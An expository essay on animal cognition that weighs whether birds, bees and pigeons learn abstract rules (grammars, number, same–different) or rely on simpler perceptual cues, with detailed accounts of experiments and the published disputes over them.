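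This argument does not apply to a few short strings. If n never exceeds four, a list of the four correct strings is enough. An animal that only has to tell AABB from ABAB can use the second sound alone, which is an A in AABB and a B in ABAB. Even an animal that mastered long strings might be counting the A's and B's without matching each A to its own B, the way a listener matches the cat to the scratching and the dog to the barking.

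### Tamarins and starlings

Fitch and Hauser (2004), in *Computational Constraints on Syntactic Processing in a Nonhuman Primate*, tested cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, with strings of four or six spoken syllables. Male voices spoke one category of syllable and female voices the other. The monkeys heard one pattern in the evening, and the next morning the experimenters noted when they looked towards a speaker that played violations of it (The New York Times, 2006). Tamarins used to (AB)ⁿ noticed when the pattern changed, but those used to AⁿBⁿ did not. People noticed the change in both directions. Fitch and Hauser concluded that tamarins could learn only the simpler grammar, (AB)ⁿ.

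However, a lack of unlimited memory can't explain this failure, because the second syllable revealed the change. The tamarins may have had trouble with the sounds themselves, because the strings were in human speech and tamarins have a small repertoire of calls, which they do not learn from others.

Starlings are better suited to such a test, because they learn long songs made of short units called motifs. Gentner, Fenn and colleagues (2006), in *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds*, arranged eight rattles and eight warbles from one male's song into eight AABB and eight ABAB sequences. They trained eleven starlings with a *go/no-go* procedure, in which a bird earns food by responding to one pattern and must not respond to the other. Nine learned the task, after about 30,000 trials on average, and the slowest took 56,200.

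The experimenters measured performance by d′ ("d-prime"), which compares how often a bird responds to the two patterns and corrects for how readily it responds in general. A bird that responds equally often to both has a d′ of 0. A bird that responds to 69% of the go sequences and 31% of the others has a d′ of about 1, and rates of 84% and 16% give about 2.

Four starlings went on to be tested with sixteen new AABB and ABAB sequences. Their average d′ over the first 100 trials was 1.08, so they had not merely memorised the training sequences. The experimenters then mixed *probes*, or occasional test strings, into these birds' ordinary training and gave food or a short time-out after them at random, so that the birds could not learn the right answers from them. The birds had trained only on strings of four sounds, and their average d′ was 1.63 for new strings of that length, 1.37 for strings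 of six and 1.27 for strings of eight.

Some probes had unequal numbers of A's and B's. A bird that accepted any run of A's followed by any run of B's should have treated ABBB, AAAB, AABBB and AAABB like AABB. Gentner and colleagues compared each of these four with AABB, AAABBB and AAAABBBB, and reported significant differences in all twelve comparisons except the one between AABBB and AAABBB. They concluded that the birds had learned AⁿBⁿ "or a functionally equivalent rule", but conceded that a finite set of strings can never exclude every rule that needs only limited memory.

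The transfer test had a more practical weakness, because the new sequences rearranged the same sixteen motifs. Every AABB sequence, old or new, was two rattles followed by two warbles. A starling might have learned the overall sound of this pattern, as a person can recognise a style of music without analysing it.

### Eight zebra finches

van Heijningen, de Visser and colleagues (2009), in *Simple rules can explain discrimination of putative recursive syntactic structures*, addressed this weakness with zebra finches, whose songs are much simpler than a starling's. They took four types of sound from zebra finch song and collected ten examples of each. Two types served as A and B, and the other two, C and D, were kept for later. Half the birds had the types the other way round.

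Each of the eight zebra finches first learned to distinguish one ABAB song from one AABB song. The experimenters then added four more songs of each pattern, made from other examples of the A and B sound types. Over the first 200 trials, the average d′ was 0.67, and six birds told the patterns apart reliably. After more training, the experimenters replaced all ten songs with new ones, again made from A and B sounds. The average d′ was then 1.10, and seven birds told the patterns apart immediately. All eight did so in the next 300 trials. Up to this point, the finches had done the same as the starlings.

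The C and D sounds then replaced the A and B sounds in the same patterns. The average d′ fell to 0.09 over the first 200 trials, and no bird could reliably tell the patterns apart. Three birds could in the next 300 trials, but two of them soon dropped back to chance. Only male 574 kept performing at a high level. The other seven birds had to learn the task again, which suggests that they had been relying on how the A and B songs sounded.

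Bird 574 did not succeed immediately either, and correct responses continued to earn food after the switch. But the speed of his recovery suggests that he transferred something. When the birds first heard an ABAB and an AABB song, none of them could reliably tell the two apart between trials 201 and 500, whereas he did so over the same range of trials with the C and D sounds.

### Testing the eighth bird for simpler rules

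A bird can ignore the particular sounds and still use a rule much simpler than AⁿBⁿ. Van Heijningen and colleagues considered rules based on the first transition between sounds, the last transition, or an adjacent pair anywhere in the string. They tested four birds with unrewarded probes, including bird 574, whose go pattern was AABB. The table gives each rule's predictions for a bird with that go pattern, and its last line gives bird 574's average number of responses per 30 presentations. The probes used the sounds from the final stage of training, written here as A and B for simplicity.

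| Rule: respond if the string | ABAB | AABB | ABBA | BAAB | AAAA | BBBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has n A's, then n B's | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| begins with AA | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| ends with BB | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| has AA anywhere | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| has BB anywhere | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| *Bird 574's responses* | 1 | 24.5 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 8 | 23 |

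Every rule gives the right answers for ABAB and AABB, so success in training couldn't show which one a bird was using. ABBA and BAAB can identify a bird that listens for a pair anywhere in the string, but the first three rules agree on those strings too. AAAA and BBBB distinguish those three. A bird using AⁿBⁿ should have ignored BBBB, which contains no A's, but bird 574 responded to it nearly as often as to AABB. Of the rules considered, "ends with BB" made his responses most probable.

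That rule doesn't fit perfectly, because it gives no reason to respond to BAAB or AAAA more often than to ABAB. A rule about a particular type of sound also could not have carried over to new types. The rule "the last two sounds are of the same type" could have, but it predicts frequent responses to AAAA, and he made few. He had more training with the new sounds before the probes began, so he may have transferred to them using one rule and then settled on another.

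The other three birds' behaviour was easier to interpret. One responded mainly to strings that began with AA. The remaining two, for whom ABAB was the go pattern, withheld responses to any string containing AA. One of these two responded to ABBA 26 times in 30 but to BAAB only 2.5 times.

### The dispute over the starlings

These differences between individuals raised a problem for the starling study. Gentner and colleagues had also tested for simpler rules, such as attending only to the first transition. A bird using that rule, they reasoned, should distinguish AAAA from ABBA as well as it distinguished AABB from ABAB. The starlings did worse on average, so Gentner and colleagues rejected the rule. But van Heijningen and colleagues pointed out that the average d′ for AAAA against ABBA was still 0.99. Neither string belongs to either grammar, so a bird using AⁿBⁿ alone would have had no reason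 to treat them differently.

Averaging across birds can also hide simple rules. Suppose two of four birds use the first transition and two use the last, and each has a d′ of 1.6 when its rule applies and 0 when it doesn't. All four will score 1.6 for AABB against ABAB, but their average will be 0.8 on the test for the first transition and on the test for the last. Neither rule then seems to explain the birds' behaviour, although every bird is using one of them.

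Gentner, Fenn and colleagues (2010), in *Simple stimuli, simple strategies*, replied that differences in method made the zebra finch study a poor guide to starlings. They objected in particular that some pairs of sounds recurred in several training songs. A finch could have recognised all five ABAB songs by memorising just three such pairs, without learning the pattern.

In *Reply to Gentner et al*, ten Cate, van Heijningen and Zuidema (2010) noted that the starling songs also shared pairs, so six memorised pairs would have covered all eight ABAB songs. The starlings' transfer songs also contained four pairs from training and no new sounds, whereas the first completely new set for the finches had eight new sounds and only two old pairs. Memorised pairs could not explain how well the finches did on that set.

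Gentner and colleagues also rejected the demand for new types of sound as having no basis in psychological research. ten Cate and colleagues replied that psychologists routinely make the same demand in studies of human infants. They agreed that failing such a test is not in itself evidence against a grammar, but thought the test essential for finding out what a bird has learned. They had asked for the starlings' individual results to analyse them the same way, but were refused.

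The starlings' responses to strings with unequal numbers of A's and B's remain the best evidence from these birds, because neither the first nor the last transition explains why a bird would treat AABBB differently from AABB. But these responses do not establish centre-embedding, since a bird that compared the number of A's with the number of B's would also treat the two strings differently.

### When grammatical strings sound more familiar

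In 2011 Abe and Watanabe reported that Bengalese finches had learned a centre-embedding grammar in an hour by listening. The grammar matched each A sound to a particular F sound. In the string A1 A2 C1 F2 F1, for example, the opening A1 required F1 at the end, and A2 and F2 formed another pair inside them. After hearing many such strings, the birds called differently during new strings that broke the rule than during new strings that followed it.

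Beckers, Bolhuis and colleagues (2012), in *Birdsong neurolinguistics*, obtained the strings and found that grammaticality was confounded with similarity to familiar strings. Each symbol stood for one particular recording, so the "new" string A1 A2 C1 F2 F1 was identical to the familiar A1 A2 C2 F2 F1 except for the middle sound. With one mismatched sound allowed, every grammatical test string matched three familiar five-sound strings. Most ungrammatical strings matched none, and the rest matched only one. A finch could therefore have picked out the grammatical strings because they sounded familiar.

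*What do animals learn in artificial grammar studies?* (Beckers, Berwick and colleagues, 2017) reviews nine studies of birds and primates and finds the same kind of bias in the strings from all eleven experiments it examines. The review uses four measures of how closely a test string resembles a familiar one. In the table, each letter is one particular sound and the familiar string is abcde.

| Measure | More similar | Less similar |
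|---|---|---|
| Is the whole test string inside the familiar one? | bcd (yes) | bdc (no) |
| How long is the longest unbroken fragment they share? | ebcda (3 sounds) | ebcad (2 sounds) |
| How many sounds do they share from the start? | abcfg (3 sounds) | fgcde (none) |
| How many sounds match when one string slides along the other to the best position? | abfde (4 sounds) | abfed (2 sounds) |

The last measure, cross-correlation, allows for interruptions, because a bird may still recognise the rest of a familiar song after a brief noise interrupts it.

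Some of the biases were large. In one experiment, macaques looked longer when they heard strings that broke the grammar. The grammatical test strings shared fragments of four to six sounds with the familiar strings, while the ungrammatical ones shared fragments of no more than two.

In another experiment, zebra finches learned to respond to ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. In a later test they responded to ABAB and BABA but seldom to ABBA or BAAB. The experimenters suggested that the birds avoided strings in which a sound was repeated immediately. Beckers and colleagues noted that the birds could simply have remembered how the rewarded strings began, because ABAB starts with ABA while ABBA starts with the unrewarded ABB. In *Sequences and animal intelligence*, Lind and Jon-And (2025) proposed that the last three sounds mattered instead, based on a model in which the memory of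 each sound fades with time. All three explanations predict the same responses to these test strings. Testing ABAA would have separated the second explanation from the other two, since ABAA begins with a rewarded string but ends with an unrewarded one and contains a repeat.

A bias in the strings shows that a *perceptual cue* was available, but not that the animals used it. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge this and add that nobody had yet tested whether these measures predict how animals respond in such experiments. They prefer the similarity explanation because an animal has to compare sounds with memory anyway, whereas using a grammar would require further abilities. Their explanation is simpler in that sense, but it is flexible if a critic can choose among four measures after seeing the results. In five of the eleven experiments, only one of the four measures was biased. The best remedy,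 which the review recommends, is to work out in advance what each explanation predicts for each string.

The review covered only experiments in which each symbol stood for a particular sound, so it doesn't bear directly on the starlings, whose A's and B's were categories. The same problem arises in studies of people. *Exploring Variation Between Artificial Grammar Learning Experiments* notes that for almost as long as such experiments have existed, psychologists have asked whether people learn the grammar or just familiar fragments.

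### Budgerigars and wholly new sounds

*Budgerigars and zebra finches differ in how they generalize* (Spierings and ten Cate, 2016) provides the strongest evidence that a bird can transfer a pattern to completely new sounds. The study used the patterns XYX and XXY, in which X and Y can be any two sounds. In another experiment, seven-month-old infants who had heard strings such as "ga-ti-ga" could tell the pattern apart from others when all the syllables were new.

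Sixteen zebra finches and six budgerigars learned to distinguish five XYX strings from five XXY strings. They then heard unrewarded test strings, some of which, such as FEF and FFE, put familiar sounds in unfamiliar positions. In training, F had come last only in XXY strings such as BBF, and E had been in the middle only in EEB, which is also XXY. A bird that remembered which sounds went where should therefore mistake FEF for an XXY string and, by the same reasoning, FFE for an XYX string. The zebra finches made these mistakes and responded more often to the wrong pattern. The budgerigars responded according to the pattern, so memory for positions cannot explain their choices.

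When the test strings consisted entirely of new sounds, neither species told the patterns apart. But the budgerigars hardly responded to these strings. They may have learned that strings with unfamiliar sounds never brought food, in which case their lack of response is weak evidence about whether they recognised the pattern.

Spierings and ten Cate gave the budgerigars another test several months later. The birds first learned to distinguish 16 strings of familiar sounds. The researchers then abruptly replaced these with 24 strings made from four new types of zebra finch sound. Correct responses still earned food, so the birds had a reason to respond. Five of the six birds performed above chance on their first encounters with the new strings and continued to do so.

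Lind and Jon-And object that this was training, not a test, because the birds received rewards for correct responses throughout. This does weaken the evidence, because by the time a budgerigar first heard the last of the 24 strings, it had received feedback on others made from the same four sounds. Learning could be quick. The sixth bird was at chance for its first four encounters with each string but above chance on the fifth, after roughly a hundred trials.

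Still, the other five probably didn't learn the new strings from scratch. They would have had to do so within a few dozen trials, when the sixteen strings of familiar sounds had taken them about 6,500 trials on average. They more likely carried something over from the earlier training, even if feedback then helped them apply it. Giving food at random after new strings, as Gentner and colleagues did with their probes, would keep the birds responding without teaching them the answers.

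A newer experiment suggests that the budgerigars' ability may not extend beyond sound. In *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task*, Watanabe and Tsuji (2026) showed four budgerigars similar sequences of pictures. Two never learned the first set, despite more than 10,000 trials each, and a third failed at the next stage. The fourth reached the transfer test with new pictures, but classified both sequences correctly in six pairs and both incorrectly in the other six. It seemed to be following the positions of two particular pictures, and kept doing so for 15 sessions even though only correct responses brought food. Eight of ten human students learned the first set in 28.5 trials on average, then classified all 24 new sequences correctly.

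Watanabe and Tsuji suggest that budgerigars process sequences better when they hear them than when they see them, which would make sense for a bird that learns new calls throughout its life. But their method differed from the earlier one in several ways, including how the birds responded and how often they got food, and only one bird reached the crucial test. A direct comparison would need to test both sounds and pictures with the same procedure.

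### Interpreting success and failure

When an animal fails to transfer, its earlier success probably depended on something that the new items lack. For seven of the zebra finches, this was the sound of the particular song elements. But failure doesn't show that the animal can't learn the rule. It may be avoiding unfamiliar items, as the budgerigars seem to have done at first, or the training may have allowed an easier solution. Training affected what infants transferred in one experiment. Those who heard XXY strings with varied syllables transferred the pattern to new syllables, while those who heard only XXY strings ending in "di" accepted new strings only if these also ended in "di".

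If the items are really new and feedback cannot have taught the answers, success on a transfer test rules out memory for particular sounds and similarity to familiar strings. It does not show which relation among the items the animal is using. A budgerigar can separate any XYX string from any XXY string by checking whether two neighbouring sounds are the same, which requires it to remember only the sound it has just heard. It can also check whether the first and last sounds are the same, which requires it to hold the first in memory while another sound plays. Either rule would pass the transfer test. A string of three different new sounds, XYZ, would distinguish the two rules. A bird trained to respond to XYX should respond to XYZ if it only avoids immediate repeats, but not if it requires the first and last sounds to match.

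## Setting the cue against the rule: do bees use number?

In a *cue-conflict test*, the rule points to one option and the perceptual cue points to the other. Researchers need these tests because a cue can carry over to new material as easily as a rule can. A bee that has learned to land on the card with more edge will keep doing so when circles replace squares, so it will pass a transfer test without using number.

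Researchers have long disputed whether honeybees use number or a perceptual cue. In *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees* (2018), Scarlett Howard and colleagues trained bees with cards showing one to six shapes. Some bees had to choose the card with more shapes and others the card with fewer. Bees that had learned "fewer" to at least 80% accuracy then saw a blank card for the first time, and they preferred it to cards with shapes (Howard, Dyer and Avarguès-Weber, *The honey bee understands the concept of zero*, 2018). Other bees did better at telling zero from six than zero from one. Howard and colleagues concluded that honeybees place zero below one on a scale of numbers, an ability previously reported only in monkeys, a chimpanzee and a grey parrot.

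The claim is that bees have a quick sense of how many things are in view. Mirko Zanon of the University of Trento, who defends this claim, distinguishes that sense from counting in an interview with Giusti (*The Math Skills of Honey Bees*, 2026).

### Why number never varies alone

Edge length is only one of several features that usually vary with the number of shapes on a card.

| Measure | Definition |
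|---|---|
| Total area | the amount of black on the card |
| Edge length | the outlines of all the shapes, added together |
| Convex hull | the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the shapes |
| Density | the number of shapes divided by the convex hull |
| Spatial frequency | how finely dark and light alternate across the card |

An experimenter can make two cards equal on one of these measures, but this leaves or creates a difference in another. Suppose a card has n circles of equal size and total area A. Each circle has a radius of √(A/πn), so the total edge length is

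n × 2π√(A/πn) = 2√(πAn).

If the total area stays constant, total edge length grows with the square root of the number of shapes, so four circles have twice as much edge as one. The experimenter could shrink the four circles until the edge lengths match, but they would then cover only a quarter of the area. Density and convex hull can't both be matched either. Eight shapes are twice as dense as four in the same convex hull, and at the same density their hull has twice the area.

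*Towards a standardization of non-symbolic numerical experiments* (Zanon, Potrich and colleagues, 2021) describes a computer program for making such cards. The program can hold one measure of spacing and one of size constant together, but holding every measure constant at once is geometrically impossible. Experimenters usually control different measures on different cards instead, so that none of them reliably predicts the reward.

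Howard's cards all had the same total area. MaBouDi and colleagues found that the rank correlation with number was 0.93 for edge length, 0.92 for spatial frequency and 0.44 for convex hull. A value of 1 would mean that the cue and the number put the cards in exactly the same order. The blank card does not help distinguish the explanations, because it has no edge, no hull and no alternation of dark and light, and so ranks lowest on all three cues as well as on number.

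### Twenty bees and three tests

MaBouDi and colleagues trained 20 honeybees on the same kind of card, ten to choose more shapes and ten to choose fewer. Each bee faced four cards at a time, two identical correct ones with sugar solution and two identical wrong ones with bitter quinine. The cards changed places after every choice, so remembering where the sugar had been did not help. Training ended when a bee got at least eight out of ten consecutive choices right, which took 41 choices on average. In the tests, every card offered plain water. The person scoring the videos did not know which rule each bee had learned.

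The first test used a shape the bees had not met in training. The second offered two shapes against two shapes, but one pair of cards had more edge, a larger hull and a higher spatial frequency. The third, a cue-conflict test, offered three shapes against two, and the two-shape cards had higher values on all three cues. This is possible without changing the total area, because a long, thin shape has more edge than a compact one.

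| Test | Bee using only number | Bee using only the cues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shape | above 50% | above 50% | 71.3% |
| Equal number, unequal cues | 50% | below 50% | 32.5% |
| Number and cues opposed | above 50% | below 50% | 36.7% |

In the first and third tests, the score is the percentage of landings on the cards that a bee following the number rule would choose. The second test has no such card, so its score is the percentage of landings on the cards whose cues went against the bee's training.

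A score reliably below 50% means that the bees preferred the option that was not being scored. The bees landed on the cards that matched their training in edge, hull and spatial frequency 67.5% of the time when number was equal, and 63.3% of the time when number favoured the other card. In the second case, bees trained on "more" preferred two shapes to three, and bees trained on "fewer" preferred three to two. These results are unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the scores in both tests lie entirely below 50%. A bee that had learned nothing would have scored about 50% in all three tests, and one that had learned only number would not have scored below 50% in the third.

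The second test is weaker evidence than the third. Bortot, Stancher and Vallortigara (2020) trained bees to choose between different numbers of items, such as two and four, and then offered them equal numbers of items in different sizes (*Transfer from number to size reveals abstract coding of magnitude in honeybees*). As *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* summarises the result, bees connect "more" with larger sizes and "less" with smaller ones. If so, a bee that had learned number might also choose by edge length when the numbers are equal. A critic could say that Bortot's bees had learned something like size from the start. But neither reading explains why a bee that relied on number would choose two shapes over three after learning "more".

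The third test shows that the cues outweighed number when the two conflicted, but number may still have had some influence. The bees followed the cues slightly less often when number opposed them than when the cards were equal in number, as one would expect if number had a small effect. But the difference is small, and it could also arise if the cues differed less between the cards in the third test.

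### Nine model neurons

MaBouDi and colleagues modelled the cue-based explanation with a network of nine neurons, whose only input from a card is the card's spatial frequency. Seven sensory neurons each have a preferred frequency level, from 0 to 6, and fire less the further a card is from that level. All seven feed into one decision neuron through connections whose weights can change. The ninth neuron signals reward or punishment, which allows the network to learn.

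For a card at level s, the sensory neuron that prefers level f fires at

50 + 200 × exp(−(s − f)² / 12.5)

spikes per second, plus some random noise. Suppose a card at level 4 brings sugar and a card at level 2 brings quinine. The neuron that prefers level 6 fires about 195 times a second for the first card and 106 for the second, so learning strengthens its connection to the decision neuron. The neuron that prefers level 0 does the reverse, and its connection weakens. After enough training, the decision neuron fires more for higher spatial frequencies in general, and the model chooses the card that makes it fire more.

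These changes in connections are enough to handle zero. A blank card is at level 0, where the neurons with weakened connections fire most and those with strengthened connections fire least, so a model trained on "more" ranks it below the other cards even though its training included no blank cards. In a model trained on "fewer", the connections change in the opposite direction and the blank card ranks highest.

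MaBouDi and colleagues ran 50 simulated bees through the training from Howard's 2018 study. Like the real bees, the simulated ones applied "more" or "fewer" to new shapes, to numbers outside the training range and to blank cards. Howard's results therefore don't require a sense of number, though a model that reproduces an animal's behaviour may not work the way the animal does.

*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* offers a rival explanation of the same result. A network that had only processed pictures, with no training on number, developed units that responded to empty pictures as a quantity. If bee brains do something similar, a bee could order zero correctly at first sight and still be using number.

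The nine-neuron model also doesn't simulate how bees see the cards. MaBouDi and colleagues calculated the spatial frequency of each card and used the result as the model's input, so the model can explain bees' behaviour only if that calculation captures something that bees see.

### Recalculating the cards for a bee's eye

*Stimuli that fit* (Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all five from the 2018 study, challenges the calculation. It argues that earlier analyses excluded the low spatial frequencies on which bee vision depends, and that this may have made spatial frequency look more closely tied to number than it is.

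A picture can be described as a sum of striped patterns. Broad stripes have low spatial frequencies and narrow stripes have high ones. The *power spectrum* measures how strongly each frequency contributes. For black shapes on a white card of fixed size, the total power depends only on how much of the card is black. Dividing the same amount of black among more shapes moves power from the broad stripes to the narrow ones without changing the total.

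As an invented example, suppose a card with one large shape has 80 units of power at low frequencies and 20 at high ones, while a card with four small shapes has 50 at each. If we measure only the high frequencies, power seems to rise with number, from 20 units for one shape to 50 for four. But both cards have 100 units in total, so the correlation appears only because the low frequencies were left out.

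MaBouDi and colleagues' measure is more complicated than a simple total, because they averaged the power over all directions before adding it up. They also describe it as covering all frequencies, which is hard to reconcile with the criticism that earlier analyses excluded the low ones.

Zanon and colleagues recalculated the properties of the cards over the range of spatial frequencies that a bee can perceive. According to ScienceAlert's *Bees actually can count new study suggests*, they used a mathematical model based on earlier estimates of how sharply honeybees see. Within this range, the amount of visible detail varied much less consistently with the number of shapes. They conclude that the bees respond to number rather than to spatial frequency.

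The recalculation is a serious problem for the nine-neuron model. If the cards with more shapes do not reliably have a higher spatial frequency for a bee, then a bee could not have learned "more" in the way the model does. But the paper goes further in a passage quoted in Popular Science's *Honeybees understand basic math*, attributing "abstract numerical reasoning" to the bees. Ruling out spatial frequency doesn't establish this, because edge length still rises with number whenever the total area is constant.

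The recalculation also does not explain the 2021 choice tests. MaBouDi's bees learned to choose "more" and then landed more often on two shapes than on three. If spatial frequency was not responsible, edge length or convex hull may have been, because both favoured the cards with two shapes. Anyone who still holds that the bees used number would have to show that the test cards looked different to the bees from what the experimenters intended, or that the bees had learned number and something else overrode it. Separating these possibilities would take a new experiment rather than a better description of the old cards. Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test* quotes Zanon as saying that the criticism "doesn't hold" once one considers the animal's biology. That is fair for the part of the criticism that rests on spatial frequency. MaBouDi and colleagues do not appear to have published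 a reply.

### A cue is a claim about what the animal sees

A perceptual explanation needs evidence just as a rule does, because it requires that the animal can perceive the cue. Anyone can measure the edges on a card, but the animal may not be able to see them. Both sides in the bee dispute have appealed to the limits of bee vision. In 2020, critics of an experiment in which bees matched symbols to numbers suggested that bees might not see sharply enough to resolve the pictures. Six years later, Howard and her colleagues used the coarseness of bee vision to defend the claim that bees use number.

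How much detail a bee can see also depends on its distance from the pattern. *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* used patterns seven centimetres wide, which filled about 4.5 degrees of the bee's view from the entrance to the arena. From nine centimetres away, the same pattern would fill more than 40 degrees, and the bee could make out much finer detail. According to the title, bumblebees scan the items in a pattern one after another, so a single calculation for the whole card may not describe what reaches their eyes. Experiments can establish whether a bee can see a given pattern. In the standard method, bees learn to collect sugar in a Y-shaped maze and then choose between test patterns in its two arms. *Effects of object motion on visual acuity in honeybees* uses this method to test whether moving the targets changes what bees can distinguish.

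Some measures of spatial frequency may even give an estimate of number. In *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations*, Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues (2022) added up the strengths, without squaring them, of the striped patterns that make up pictures of dots, including only the lowest frequency band in each picture. The sum closely followed the number of items, whatever their size, spacing or shape.

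Power is the square of strength, so the same total power can give different total strengths. A power of 100 in a single frequency corresponds to a strength of 10, while the same power spread evenly over four frequencies gives four strengths of 5, which doubles the total to 20. "Spatial frequency" can therefore rise with number under one definition and not under another, so a critic has to say which one they think the animal uses.

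When Paul and colleagues scanned people's brains, activity in early visual areas followed this sum more closely than it followed number, while later areas contained responses tuned to particular numbers. The visual system might therefore estimate number from the striped patterns. If bees did the same, "they use spatial frequency" and "they use number" would describe two stages of one process.

Varying the contrast could still reveal whether a bee uses only the sum. The sum rises in proportion to the contrast between the shapes and the background, so a few black shapes could have a higher sum than a larger number of pale grey ones. A bee trained to choose "more" should choose the black shapes if it uses the uncorrected sum and the grey ones if it uses number, provided it can see the grey shapes clearly.

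### Bees that differ from one another

A preprint of March 2026, *A numerical bias in honeybees*, reports the opposite preference from the one MaBouDi and colleagues found. The bees learned to distinguish two items from four. In one experiment, total area and perimeter varied along with number, and in the other, the convex hull did. When tested with new cards to see which information they had learned and which they preferred, the bees relied on number most of the time.

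The two results may be compatible. Animals generally tell numbers apart more easily when the ratio between them is larger, so the preprint's comparison of two against four was easier than the two against three in MaBouDi's conflict test. MaBouDi's test also set three cues against number at once. Bees may well use number when the difference in number is large and there are few competing cues, and follow the cues when the difference is small and there are many. One could check this by running the same conflict test with two against three and two against four, keeping the difference in edge length constant.

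Individual bees in the preprint also differed. Some had a "numerical bias" and ignored the other features. Others, which the preprint calls generalists, switched between numerical and non-numerical information and favoured the latter when the two conflicted. As with the starlings, an average can hide such a split. If half the bees used each strategy, the group could score 50% on a conflict test and appear to be guessing.

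The published figures allow a rough check of whether some bees in MaBouDi's experiment consistently used number. The average in the conflict test was 36.7%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, which for 20 bees implies that individual scores typically lay about 8 points from the average. If one bee in five had followed number as firmly as the bees did in the first test, and the other four had followed the cues just as firmly, the average would still have been about 37%, but the scores would have been about twice as spread out. So these bees probably did not include a sizeable group of firm number-users.

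The same bee can also use different strategies at different times. In earlier work by MaBouDi's group, bumblebees learned to choose between shapes by relative size and seemed to have mastered the rule. When the researchers looked at the order of the choices, they found that midway through training the bees had begun to stay with an option after a reward and switch after a failure. The overall score did not reveal this change in strategy.

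Testing one cue at a time is especially unreliable with generalists. A bee that has learned both edge length and convex hull can use the hull when a test removes edge length, and edge length when a test removes the hull. Each test then seems to show that the bee doesn't use the cue that was removed. MaBouDi and colleagues therefore recommend varying all the cues during training and testing them together afterwards. In one of their experiments, bumblebees saw ten cards at once, including pairs that had the same number of shapes but differed in a single cue, such as edge length. The bees chose the two cards in such a pair equally often, which suggests that they were not using that cue.

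Even this result did not convince MaBouDi and colleagues that the bumblebees had a true sense of number. A bee that inspects shapes one by one, remembering which it has just visited, takes longer to inspect a card with more shapes, so it could have learned how long the correct card takes.

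## Graded responses: same and different, or more and less varied?

In a same–different task, an animal makes one response when the items in a display match and another when they don't. Psychologists treat this as a test for a rule because no single item gives the answer. If a picture of a key appears as often beside another key as beside a shoe, an animal that only recognises keys will be right half the time. To do better, it has to relate one item to the other.

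However, a display of different items is also more varied than a display of identical ones, so an animal could succeed by responding to variety. A cue-conflict test like the one for bees is hard to build here, because no display is both uniform and varied. Researchers can instead use partly varied displays. An animal that checks whether all the items match should switch to the other response as soon as one item differs, while one that responds to variety should switch gradually as variety increases.

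### Sixteen icons at a time

In 1983 Wright and colleagues taught monkeys and pigeons to make one response to two identical slides and another to two different ones. Both monkeys transferred almost perfectly to new pictures, but none of the pigeons did well. According to *Conclusions*, the last part of Young and Wasserman's online review of their own research, Wright's team thought that monkeys might be able to learn the same-different concept and pigeons might not.

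In *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination*, Young and Wasserman describe getting better results from pigeons in 1997 by showing them more items at once. Each display had 16 computer icons scattered over a five-by-five grid, either all the same or all different. Four pigeons learned to peck one coloured button for "same" and another for "different". A correct choice brought food, and after a wrong one the bird had to repeat the trial. After 4,800 trials the pigeons were right 93% of the time. With 16 icons they had not seen in training, they were right 79% of the time, so they had learned more than the look of particular icons.

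The experimenters then mixed the two kinds of display. Some arrays had two icons with eight copies each, others had four with four copies each, and others had eight with two copies each. The more varied the array, the more often the pigeons chose "different". This pattern also held when some of the 16 icons were identical and the rest all differed, from 14 identical icons up to 14 different ones. A bird that checked whether all the icons matched would have called every one of these arrays "different", and a bird that checked whether they all differed would have called every one "same".

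The pigeons might have been responding to the number of types of icon in each array. To control for this, every mixed array in a final experiment had four types, in proportions ranging from 13 copies of one icon and one each of the other three to four copies of each. The pigeons still chose "different" more often for the more even mixtures.

### Measuring variety

Young and Wasserman measured variety by *entropy*, a quantity from information theory. If p is the proportion of icons in the display that are of a given type, the entropy in bits is

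H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where Σ means adding up over all the types. With 16 identical icons there is one type, p is 1 and log₂ 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0 bits. With 16 different icons, each p is 1/16 and log₂(1/16) is −4. Each type contributes 4/16, and the sixteen contributions add up to 4 bits. With only two icons, both different, each p is 1/2 and each type contributes 1/2, which gives 1 bit.

You can think of a bit as a yes-or-no question. Suppose you want to find out which type of icon somebody has picked from the display. You need no questions if all the icons are identical, one if there are two types, and four if there are sixteen, because each question can halve the possibilities.

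The table gives the entropy of some of the displays. The last column is for an imaginary pigeon that looks at two icons chosen at random and applies the same–different rule to them without error.

| Display | Entropy (bits) | Chance that two randomly chosen icons differ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 identical icons | 0 | 0% |
| 13, 1, 1 and 1 copies of four icons | 0.99 | 35% |
| 10, 3, 2 and 1 copies | 1.50 | 59% |
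| 7, 5, 3 and 1 copies | 1.75 | 72% |
| 4 copies of each of four icons | 2 | 80% |
| 2 copies of each of eight icons | 3 | 93% |
| 16 different icons | 4 | 100% |
| Two different icons, nothing else | 1 | 100% |

The imaginary pigeon uses a same–different rule, but its responses are graded too. It looks at only part of the display, so it is more likely to find a mismatch when the display is more varied. Graded responses alone therefore don't rule out a same–different rule.

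Displays with only two icons distinguish the explanations better. The imaginary pigeon would call two different icons "different" every time, or about half the time if it sometimes looked at the same icon twice. A pigeon that responds to entropy has learned one response for 0 bits and another for 4. Two different icons have an entropy of 1 bit, which is closer to 0, so that pigeon should call them "same". *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination* reports that real pigeons consistently called them "same". As the experimenters removed icons, the birds kept calling identical icons "same" but increasingly called different icons "same" too.

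The encyclopaedia article *Comparative Cognition* reports that pigeons trained on large displays fall to chance when only two items remain, which this result also explains. A bird that calls every pair "same" scores at chance without guessing, because that answer is correct for half of them.

Across three experiments with mixed arrays, entropy accounted for 85% of the variation in responses between types of display, compared with 70% for the number of icon types and 60% for the frequency of the most common icon. Entropy also correctly predicted that pigeons trained from the start on smaller displays would learn more slowly, because the difference in entropy between "same" and "different" is smaller in those displays.

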